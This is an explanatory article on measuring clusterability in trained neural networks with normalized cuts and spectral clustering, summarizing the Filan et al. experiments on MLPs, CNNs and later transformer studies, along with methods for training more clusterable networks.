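# Clusterability and modularity in trained neural networks

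## How a network's clusterability is measured

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on the total, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, such as naming the digit in a picture. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and the finished network comes with no map of which neurons do what. A network's clusterability is how well its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Between 2020 and 2022, a team mostly at UC Berkeley studied clusterability in networks that classify images and found that trained networks are often, though not always, more clusterable than random ones.

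Researchers look for clusters in a network because they want to understand what it is computing. Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which collects much of this work, starts from the worry that two networks can behave identically on every training example and still pursue different goals in a richer environment. It would therefore help to know what each network computes internally. Many researchers try to find out by treating neurons, or combinations of neurons, as representations of features that people recognize, such as an edge or a wheel. Filan leans towards another view, taken from a 2016 textbook on deep learning, in which a network is a computer program with several steps and each layer holds the state of the program's memory after another batch of instructions. Some of that memory may be used for bookkeeping, such as a counter,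 and correspond to nothing in the input image. This view suggests looking for subroutines in the network.

Subroutines have to be larger than single neurons to be useful to find. Filan notes that the largest networks have trillions of parameters and that one neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, so nobody can go through them one at a time. Doing so would not help much in a system without modules anyway, because understanding each component requires understanding a large fraction of the rest. In a modular system, an engineer can study each part in isolation and then put the results together. Filan splits modularity into structural separation, meaning that the network has distinguishable parts, and functional specialization, meaning that each part does its own job. Clusterability concerns only structural separation. Testing whether the clusters also do separate jobs requires different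 experiments, which had mixed results.

*Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod et al., March 2020) introduced the measure and applied it to small networks. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) superseded it a year later, with a wider range of networks and two methods for making them more clusterable. Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote both papers, and Stephen Casper joined them for the second. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley describes the team as its researchers and former interns. The new title reflects a change in vocabulary. The 2020 paper used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably, while the 2021 paper uses "clusterability" and treats modularity as something that clusterability gives reason to hope for.

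### From a network to a graph

The method first turns the network into a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), where each edge has a numerical strength. The simplest case is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. Each neuron becomes a vertex, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them.

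This step discards the signs of the weights, the biases, and the direction of the computation. A weight of −3 and a weight of +3 give the same edge, which is reasonable if the question is how much one neuron depends on another. The method also doesn't use the training data or run the network on any images, so it treats two neurons that always fire together as unrelated unless the weights connect them.

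For example, a toy network has two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 3, and the weights from A to D and from B to C are 1. The weight matrix, with a row for each input, is [[3, 1], [1, 3]]. The corresponding graph has four vertices and four edges, two strong and two weak.

The MLPs in the experiments are larger. A typical one takes 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and has four hidden layers of 256 neurons between its 784 inputs and 10 outputs. Its graph has 1,818 vertices and close to 400,000 edges. Many of the experiments then prune the network, setting its smallest weights to zero as training continues, until 90% of them are gone and about 40,000 edges remain. Neurons that lose all their connections are dropped from the graph. Filan and colleagues chose pruning because pressure to limit connections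 is a plausible cause of modularity in biological systems. Some networks also train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step to reduce overfitting. Dropout affects the trained weights, but the graph is built from them in the same way.

In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each vertex of the graph is a channel in a hidden layer, meaning the map of responses that one filter produces across the whole image. Channels are the natural unit because a CNN slides small filters over the image, applying the same few weights at every position. A small grid of weights, often three by three, connects each channel to each channel in the next layer. The strength of the edge between them is the grid's L1 norm, which is the sum of its absolute values. Using the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gave similar results. Where the network applies batch normalization,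 which rescales a channel's values, the method rescales the weights to match. The method leaves out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so a CNN's score covers only the convolutional layers in between.

A drawback of computing clusterability from weights alone is that two networks with identical behavior can receive different scores. In a network that uses ReLU, the common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling changes the graph, however, and can change its clusterability. (Multiplying all the weights in the graph by the same number does not change the score, which depends only on ratios.) Strictly, the method measures how a network's weights encode a function.

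### Scoring a division into clusters

Suppose someone proposes a division of the vertices into k clusters. The score for it is the normalized cut, or n-cut, and it rests on two simpler quantities. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a cluster is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For each cluster one takes the weight of the edges that leave it, divides by its volume, and adds up the results:

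n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total edge weight between cluster Xᵢ and all the other clusters. A low n-cut means a good division.

In the toy network every neuron has degree 4. Pairing the strongly linked neurons, A with C and B with D, gives two clusters of volume 8. Two edges of weight 1 run between them, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Pairing A with D and B with C instead cuts both strong edges and gives 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. Separating the inputs from the outputs cuts every edge and gives 2, the worst possible score with two clusters. Neurons in the same layer share no edges, so layers make very bad clusters by this measure, and a good cluster has to span more than one layer.

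Dividing by volume guards against trivial answers. Minimizing only the total weight of the edges between clusters often just splits off one vertex from the rest, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Under n-cut, a lone neuron adds a full 1 to the score because all of its edge weight leaves the cluster. In the toy network, splitting off A alone gives an n-cut of 4/4 + 4/12, or about 1.33. Trivial answers can still occur when a small group of neurons has almost no connection to the rest. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero for this reason in networks trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. They retrained those networks, reasoning that a few isolated neurons are weak evidence about the structure of most of the network.

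The n-cut can also be described in terms of probability. Suppose we cut every edge in the middle, leaving each of its two neurons with a stub that carries the weight of the whole edge. We then pick one of the k clusters at random, and pick one of the stubs attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the stub's weight. The chance that the stub belongs to an edge leading out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. So n-cut/k is roughly the share of edge weight that crosses cluster boundaries, except that every cluster counts equally, whatever its volume. For the toy network it is 0.5/2, or a quarter, which matches the 2 of the 8 units of weight attached to each cluster that lead out of it. *Unsupervised spectral learning* (2012) gives an equivalent description with a random walk, in which a walker steps from vertex to vertex and is more likely to follow stronger edges. The n-cut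 is the sum, over the clusters, of the walker's chance of leaving that cluster at the next step, so when the n-cut is low, the walker tends to stay in its current cluster.

### Finding a good division

One can try every division of four neurons, but not every division of 1,818 neurons into 12 clusters. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. The two papers therefore use an approximate method, spectral clustering, in a version that Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik published in 2000 for dividing images into regions.

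Spectral clustering uses two tables: A holds the edge weights between all pairs of neurons, and D has the neurons' degrees down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and the normalized Laplacian is D⁻¹L. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, so together they place every neuron at a point in k-dimensional space. The k-means algorithm then sorts these points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

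von Luxburg derives the connection between eigenvectors and cuts, which is easiest to follow for two clusters. Each neuron i is given a number fᵢ, and each edge between neurons i and j adds its weight times (fᵢ − fⱼ)² to a sum. The sum is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. If f takes one particular positive value throughout the first cluster and one particular negative value throughout the second, with both values depending on the clusters' volumes, this sum divided by the volume of the whole graph is exactly the n-cut. Finding the two-valued list that minimizes this sum is the original hard problem. If f may take any real values, subject to side conditions that exclude the useless solution of giving every neuron the same number, the problem becomes easy, and the answer is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. The k-means algorithm then turns this list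 of real numbers back into a division of the neurons.

In the toy network, that eigenvector is (1, −1, 1, −1) for A, B, C and D. The strong edges add nothing to the sum because each joins two nodes with equal values. Each weak edge adds 1 × 2² = 4. The total of 8, divided by the graph's volume of 16, is 0.5, which matches the earlier n-cut exactly because the eigenvector happens to take only two values. A and C share one value and B and D share the other, so the nodes are already grouped before k-means runs.

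On larger graphs, the spectral method may not find the best division, and von Luxburg says it comes with no guarantee of quality. On graphs shaped like a ladder with some rungs missing, a closely related method cuts lengthwise through many rungs when a crosswise cut through two edges would be enough, and the error grows with the size of the ladder. Von Luxburg says people use the spectral method mainly because it reduces to standard linear algebra. Filan and colleagues define a network's n-cut as the n-cut of whatever division the algorithm returns, so their figures are upper limits on the lowest possible n-cut. Because they use the same algorithm on every network they compare, the comparison could mislead only if the algorithm missed the best division by much more in some networks than in others.

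### Deciding what counts as low

An n-cut of 9 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a network were divided into 12 clusters of equal volume without regard to its connections, about eleven twelfths of the edge weight would run between clusters, and the n-cut would be about 11. The algorithm finds a lower n-cut than that even on networks with no learned structure, because it exploits accidental patterns in random weights. The papers therefore use two baselines.

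The simpler baseline is the network before training, when its weights are random. In 2021 Filan and colleagues found n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 for randomly initialized MLPs at k = 12, 10.90 to 10.95 for a small CNN, and 8.45 to 8.63 for VGG-16, a larger CNN. Each architecture therefore needs its own baseline. Filan and colleagues call a decrease in n-cut an increase in absolute clusterability.

Training changes the sizes of a network's weights as well as their arrangement. Uneven weights can raise absolute clusterability by themselves, because they let the algorithm divide the network by cutting edges with little total weight. Pruning is the extreme case, since once 90% of the edges are gone, almost any arrangement of the rest is easier to divide. To isolate the effect of arrangement, the team compares each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. For an MLP, they randomly rearrange the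 entries of each layer's weight matrix 50 times, then turn each copy into a graph, cluster it and record its n-cut. For a CNN, they shuffle the edge weights after building the graph, so that each small grid of filter weights stays intact but connects a different pair of channels. Every copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including zeros. A network has relative clusterability if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

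Shuffling the toy network's four weights changes their positions but not their values, and might produce [[3, 3], [1, 1]], where A has two strong edges and B two weak ones. The best division now puts A with one output and B with the other, which cuts edges of weight 3 and 1. The clusters have volumes 10 and 6, so the n-cut is 4/10 + 4/6, about 1.07, more than twice the original's 0.5.

To test such comparisons for significance, the team counts how many shuffled copies do at least as well as the trained network. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* gives the general rule that, with R random copies, the p-value is the real network's rank among all of them divided by R + 1. A network that beats all 50 of its shuffles ranks first of 51, so p is 1/51, or about 0.02. That is the lowest value 50 shuffles can give, however large the gap between the network and its shuffles.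 To measure that gap, the 2021 paper adds a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the average of its shuffles.

The toy network could never pass this test, even though no arrangement of its weights has a lower n-cut. Two 3s and two 1s fit into a two-by-two matrix in six distinct ways. The original and its mirror image, [[1, 3], [3, 1]], both score 0.5, and the other four score about 1.07. About a third of random shuffles therefore tie with the original, and p stays near one third no matter how many shuffles one draws. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights has so many possible arrangements that chance ties are not a practical concern.

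Shuffling changes the neurons' degrees as well as their grouping. In the toy network all four degrees were 4; after the shuffle they are 6, 2, 4 and 4. Neurons in real networks also differ in how well connected they are (a pixel in the corner of an MNIST image, for example, is almost always blank), and shuffling evens out such differences or creates new ones. These changes may account for part of any gap between a network and its shuffles. The two baselines can also disagree, because training may lower the n-cut from its initial value but leave it above that of the shuffled weights.

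Figures from the two papers need care, because the 2020 paper divides networks into 4 clusters and the 2021 paper into 12. Filan and colleagues picked four in 2020 to save computation while avoiding too simple a division, and at that setting randomly initialized MLPs score between 2.3 and 2.45. The gap between 2.4 and 10.3 has nothing to do with the networks. In 2021 Filan and colleagues also clustered the same kind of network, a pruned MLP trained on MNIST without dropout, at several values of k:

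| Number of clusters (k) | Mean n-cut | n-cut divided by k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 0.74 |

Splitting a network into more clusters puts a larger share of the weight between clusters, so scores computed with different values of k are not comparable even after dividing by k. A network that scores 2.0 in the 2020 paper and one that scores 8.9 in the 2021 paper can be equally clusterable.

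## When trained networks are more clusterable than random ones

Whether training produces a clusterable network depends on the architecture and the training method. In the 2021 experiments, MLPs trained on small images without a penalty on large weights were usually more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Small CNNs mostly did not meet this standard, and a mid-sized CNN met it reliably only when training combined dropout with pruning. Six large CNNs met it, some by very little. All n-cuts below use 12 clusters except where noted.

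### Multi-layer perceptrons

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in the same format. They trained five networks for each combination of dataset and training method, and measured each one just before pruning and again at the end. Before any training, such networks have n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4. The averages for MNIST were:

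| Training method | Pruned? | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
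| L2 penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Plain training lowered the n-cut only slightly, but no shuffled copy scored as low as its original. Pruning widened the gap, and pruning with dropout widened it further. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. On both datasets, every network trained plainly or with dropout had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, with or without pruning.

Dropout made the networks more clusterable, which surprised the team. Dropout should encourage each neuron to draw on many others, since any of them might be switched off, and that ought to blur the boundaries between clusters. The team listed the reason for the increase as an open question.

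The exceptions come from penalties on large weights. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them towards zero. Before pruning, networks trained with it had lower n-cuts than those trained without a penalty, so they were more clusterable in absolute terms, but shuffling their weights produced far lower n-cuts. One likely reason is that L1 leaves a few strong weights among many negligible ones. Shuffling scatters the strong weights into small groups that barely connect and are easy to separate, whereas in a working network they have to join up to carry information from the pixels to the outputs. L2 penalties, which grow with the sum of squares, gave mixed results.

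Even without these penalties, MLPs can fail the test on harder images. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a revised version of the team's first paper, includes MLPs trained on shrunken, grayscale images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With four clusters and 320 shuffles per network, only one of ten pruned networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. Before pruning, all ten were less clusterable than all their shuffles. With dropout, nine of ten pruned networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Both groups reached about 42% test accuracy, so poor learning does not explain the difference. The 2021 experiments used CIFAR-10 only for CNNs.

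### Convolutional networks

The small CNN in the 2021 experiments had three convolutional layers of 64 channels and n-cuts of 10.90 to 10.95 before training. Training usually lowered its n-cut, but rarely below that of its shuffles. On MNIST, plain training with pruning gave 10.46, against 10.03 for the shuffles. Across all training methods and both datasets, none of the 40 n-cuts measured after pruning was lower than that of every shuffle. Before pruning, 13 of 40 were, and ten of those came from networks trained with an L2 penalty. On MNIST, the L2 networks had an average n-cut of 8.05 before pruning, against 10.25 for their shuffles, but pruning removed this advantage.

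For CIFAR-10, the team used a version of VGG-16, a deeper CNN whose n-cut starts at 8.45 to 8.63. Dropout with pruning gave an n-cut of 6.34, against 7.98 for shuffles, and all five runs scored lower than every shuffle. With an added L2 penalty, the n-cut was 6.14 against 7.99, and four of five runs scored lower than every shuffle. Only one run under any other recipe did so. Pruning without dropout gave 8.13 against 3.60. L1 with pruning gave the lowest n-cut, 4.70, but the shuffles of those networks averaged 0.74. Shuffled weights have no learned modules, so the 0.74 presumably reflects groups of channels that are nearly disconnected from the rest.

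The team also downloaded six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffles. Five were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, was more clusterable than all but one. The last two columns below give the difference in clusterability between each network and the average of its shuffles, as a percentage and in standard deviations.

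| Network | n-cut | Shuffles (mean ± standard deviation) | Gap (%) | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 5.0 | about 22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 4.2 | about 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2 | about 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9 | about 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4 | about 60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1 | about 5 |

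A larger percentage gap in n-cut is not necessarily more statistically significant here. ResNet-50's n-cut is only 1.4% lower than that of its shuffles, but it lies dozens of standard deviations below them because the shuffles hardly differ from one another. ResNet-18 has the largest percentage gap and the smallest in standard deviations. The table includes only one trained copy of each network, so it cannot show how much the result would vary if someone trained the same architecture again.

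The low absolute scores at the bottom of the table are mostly due to architecture. In a network with dozens of layers, a cluster can consist of several consecutive layers, so that only the connections at its two ends leave it. Shuffling weights within layers preserves this division, which would explain why the shuffles of ResNet-50 also score about 4.2. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its modular design.

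### What the networks have to learn

A network's n-cut might fall because training changes its weights thousands of times, regardless of what it learns. To test this, the team generated 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels and trained MLPs on them for the usual 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The networks stayed at chance accuracy. Before pruning, their n-cuts averaged 10.29 without dropout and 10.27 with it, no lower than at initialization. After pruning, the averages were 9.34 and 9.31, almost identical to those of the shuffles, and none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

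Clusters might take longer to form on noise, so the team repeated the experiment with 1,000 epochs. They again found no drop before pruning and no advantage over shuffles afterwards. The results were less clear in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four clusters. Four of its 20 networks beat all 320 shuffles, when almost none would be expected to by chance, and the team described the result as "somewhat ambiguous".

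To make the noise learnable, the team then cut the dataset to 3,000 images, trained for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 more with it, and showed the images in the same order every time. Without dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels perfectly and were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. Their average was also slightly lower than the 8.88 for plain, pruned networks trained on real digits. With dropout, average training accuracy was only 21%, and six of ten networks were more clusterable than their shuffles.

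These experiments suggest that clusters develop when a network succeeds in fitting its data. They do not perfectly isolate the effect of learning, because the fixed order of the images was also new. Random noise contains no edges, wheels or other reusable parts for a subroutine to detect, so a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions without having learned anything that a person would recognize as a meaningful sub-task.

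### Tasks designed to reward parallel work

If clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently, tasks that divide naturally should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which two images sit side by side, squeezed to fit the usual 28-by-28 frame. In the "different" version, the two images come from random classes, and the label is the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could solve this by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. In the "same" version, the control, both images belong to one class, which is the label.

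In all 20 measurements on the "different" version, the trained network was more clusterable than every one of its shuffles, compared with 13 of 20 on the control. On MNIST after pruning, the "different" networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while the control networks had 8.92, against 9.04. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps between networks and shuffles were much closer in size (0.41 for the "different" version and 0.35 for the control), and the "different" networks had the higher n-cuts, meaning they were less clusterable. The prediction therefore holds for relative clusterability but not consistently for absolute clusterability. The "different" task also appears to be harder, since test accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST pairs was about 72%, compared with 94% for the control.

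For CNNs, the team used "stack" datasets, which place the two images in separate input channels, like the color channels of a photograph. Side-by-side images would be hard to process separately because convolution and pooling treat different positions within a channel alike. Networks trained on different images had somewhat lower n-cuts than those trained on matching ones. However, only four of the 20 n-cuts measured in the different-image networks were lower than those of every shuffled version, all before pruning, compared with none of the 20 in the controls.

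Two further tasks gave conflicting results. In one, an MLP received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as x² and xy. Computing the shared terms separately and then adding them up would be efficient, and in 28 of 30 measurements the trained network was more clusterable than every shuffled version. Networks trained with an L1 penalty were also more clusterable than every shuffled version in eight of ten cases, so the penalty does not rule out relative clusterability on every task.

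In the other, the team mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled separate kinds of input, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either dataset alone. Pruned networks without dropout instead scored 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. In the dissertation, Filan sums up the dataset experiments as "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory".

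### Whether pruning explains the clusters

Critics can reasonably object that pruning is bound to produce clusters, since sparse graphs are easier to divide. Pruning lowered the n-cut by about 0.95 even in the networks that learned nothing from noise, compared with 1.14 in plain MNIST networks. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) reports a similar effect in networks that classify chest X-rays. Three pruning methods all raised the networks' Newman's modularity, a score that compares the connection weight inside groups with the amount expected by chance.

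Filan replied that sparse graphs need not be clusterable. Expander graphs have few edges, but every sizeable group of their vertices keeps many connections to the rest. Filan concedes that these graphs are not layered like a neural network, so they show only that a graph can in principle be sparse without being clusterable. The reply's stronger point is that pruned MLPs are more clusterable than shuffled copies with exactly the same number of zeros. Unpruned MLPs are also more clusterable than their shuffles, and pruning made small CNNs do worse in this comparison. The objection therefore explains much of the drop in absolute n-cut, but not the gap between a trained MLP and its shuffles.

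Pruning might still help by choosing which connections to remove. To separate that choice from the sizes of the surviving weights, the team shuffled only the non-zero weights, so that every copy kept the same pattern of connections. In the representative networks that they plotted, the original beat these copies too. The full results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, again with four clusters, are more mixed:

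| Pruned MLPs | Networks that beat all 320 pattern-preserving shuffles |
|---|---|
| MNIST, no dropout | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no dropout | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 7 of 10 |

For MNIST networks with dropout, the average n-cut was 1.84, compared with 1.90 for pattern-preserving shuffles and 2.04 for full shuffles. The pattern of surviving connections accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and the placement of strong and weak weights within that pattern accounts for the rest. Without dropout, the pattern in MNIST networks was usually less clusterable than a random one, but the placement of the weights compensated for this.

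### How large the effect is

Even the networks with the clearest results are far from modular in an engineer's sense. In a pruned MNIST network trained with dropout, the n-cut is 8.35, so roughly 70% of the connection weight (8.35/12) crosses cluster boundaries, compared with 77% for its shuffles and about 86% for an untrained network. For the CIFAR-10 VGGs trained with dropout and pruning, the share is 53%, compared with 66% for their shuffles. The team acknowledged in 2020 that their trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

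If 70% of a cluster's connection weight leads outside it, one cannot expect to understand it by looking only inside. The measurements support only the weaker claim that training arranges weights in a way that random shuffling almost never reproduces.

### Sensitivity to the number of clusters

The results also depend on how many clusters the algorithm has to find. Filan and colleagues repeated the tests on pruned MLPs with 4, 7 and 10 clusters and got broadly the same results as with 12. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was more clusterable than all its shuffles. The plain MNIST networks scored 0.333, making them slightly less clusterable than their shuffles, which scored 0.330.

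A likely explanation is that the lowest-scoring way to split these MLPs in two separates the pixels and the first hidden layer from all later layers. If all the surviving weights were the same size, that split would score about 0.34, close to the observed value. Shuffling within layers does not change the total weight between one layer and the next, so the original and its shuffles would get almost the same score. If so, two clusters are too few to detect structure within the layers. The team similarly conjectured that their results hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

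CIFAR-10 fits this account less well. Of the ten MLPs trained on it without dropout, nine were more clusterable than all their shuffles when divided into two clusters, but only one was when divided into four. Someone who tested only two clusters would conclude that CIFAR-10 produces clusterable MLPs and MNIST does not, the opposite of the conclusion from four.

A further weakness of the L2 results is that the reported averages leave out some of the networks L2 training produces, because the team retrained those with n-cuts near zero. This choice does not affect the results for plain training and dropout.

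### Transformers and other later measurements

In the closest later counterpart to these experiments, *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied the n-cut method to DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Vision transformers alternate small MLP blocks with attention layers, which pass information between patches of an image. DeiT-III has 12 MLP blocks, each with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs. Zhang divided each block into 12 clusters and compared it with 20 shuffled versions of it.

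Without pruning, the blocks' n-cuts were on average 0.27 below those of their shuffles. The gap was 0.45 in the first three blocks and only 0.10 in the ninth. Pruning 70% of the weights and retraining raised the average gap to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03, though the 90% pruned model lost about twenty percentage points of accuracy. Against shuffles that kept the pattern of surviving weights, the gaps were 0.33 at 70% pruning and 0.48 at 90%. As in the MNIST networks with dropout, much of the advantage after heavy pruning came from which connections survived.

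Zhang also found that 20% of the clusters in the unpruned model each contained less than 1% of their block's neurons, and about 40% did after pruning. All these tiny clusters together held at most 1.5% of the neurons. N-cut counts every cluster equally, so a few well-separated tiny clusters can noticeably lower the score even when most of the block stays connected. The measurements also exclude the attention layers and treat each block separately, so they cannot detect clusters that span the whole transformer.

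Other recent work uses Newman's modularity, so its scores are not comparable with n-cuts. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that a positive score emerges during training in the weight matrices of BDH-GPU, a model intended to link transformers with models of the brain. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2, linking heads that communicate with each other. The 133 heads in the largest connected part split into five groups with a score of 0.283. This score alone does not show how GPT-2 compares with a random network, because the algorithm searches for a high-scoring division and can find one with a positive score even in a random graph.

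The choice of algorithm also matters. The GPT-2 analysis used the Louvain method, a standard way to find groups in networks without fixing the number of groups in advance. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that on MLPs this method tends to produce groups that span too few layers, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. Any method that sorts whole neurons into groups can also miss structure spread across neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) used combinations of neurons to separate two tasks in networks where no division of the individual neurons could separate them.

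## Training networks to be more clusterable

Ordinary training leaves most of an MLP's connection weight crossing cluster boundaries. In 2021, Filan and colleagues therefore tried to separate the clusters better, either by adding a penalty during training or by arranging the weights into clusters beforehand. Both methods lowered the n-cut of MLPs, but nothing in either one makes the clusters match sub-tasks. Later methods have had the same problem, and the clearest gains in interpretability have come from removing connections without trying to form clusters.

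### Penalizing eigenvalues

Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights. The n-cut can jump, because a tiny change in a weight can make the clustering algorithm return a different division. The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian also indicate how easily a graph divides, and they change smoothly as long as they are distinct.

If a graph consists of k pieces with no edges between them, its k smallest eigenvalues are all zero. If every neuron in one piece has the value 1 and every other neuron has the value 0, no edge joins neurons with different values, so the sum of squared differences that defines the eigenvalue is zero. The same is true for each piece. Weak links between the pieces raise these eigenvalues slightly.

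The Cheeger inequalities supply the converse, that a small second eigenvalue guarantees a good two-way division. Let h be the lowest ratio, over all two-way divisions, of the edge weight cut to the volume of the smaller side. Then

λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂)

and the n-cut of the best division is at most 2h. In the toy network λ₂ is 0.5, so h must lie between 0.25 and 1. Its actual value is 2/8, or 0.25. James Lee, Shayan Oveis Gharan and Luca Trevisan extended the result to k clusters in 2014, with a guarantee that weakens as k grows. Pushing down the kth eigenvalue should therefore make a network easier to divide into k clusters.

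To differentiate an eigenvalue, the team uses D⁻¹ᐟ²LD⁻¹ᐟ², a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues as the normalized Laplacian. If u is the unit eigenvector for λ, a small change ε in the matrix entry at row i and column j changes λ by uᵢuⱼε. The chain rule then gives the derivative of λ with respect to each weight. In the toy network, the derivative of λ₂ is about +0.19 for each weak edge and −0.06 for each strong one, so gradient descent weakens the edges between the clusters and strengthens those inside them.

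A network could also lower the penalty by rescaling its neurons' weights without changing what it computes. To prevent this, the team rescales every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias have a fixed overall size.

Computing eigenvalues seemed too slow for large networks (the team later traced most of the slowness to a coding problem), so the test used MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The penalty applied to the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Each row averages ten networks:

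| Eigenvalue penalty? | Pruned? | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks even more. It seems to have made the weights more uneven rather than better arranged. The paper describes the penalized networks as more clusterable relative to their shuffles too, but on average this holds only after pruning, where the gap between networks and shuffles grew from 0.32 to 0.80. The error rate also rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, a large increase for a task this easy.

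### Starting with clusters

The second method takes less computation because it adjusts the weights only once, after the usual random initialization. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of c tags, then multiplies each weight between neurons with different tags by β, a number between 0 and 1, and each weight between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). Training then proceeds as normal.

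For MLPs they chose c = 10 and β = 0.6, so the factor within a tag is 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6. A random pair of neurons has a one in ten chance of sharing a tag, so the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1. The mean size of the weights therefore stays the same, but the share of the total weight between hidden layers that is within tags rises from 10% to 46%.

| Dataset | Pruned? | n-cut, normal start | n-cut, clusterable start | Shuffles, clusterable start |
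|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |

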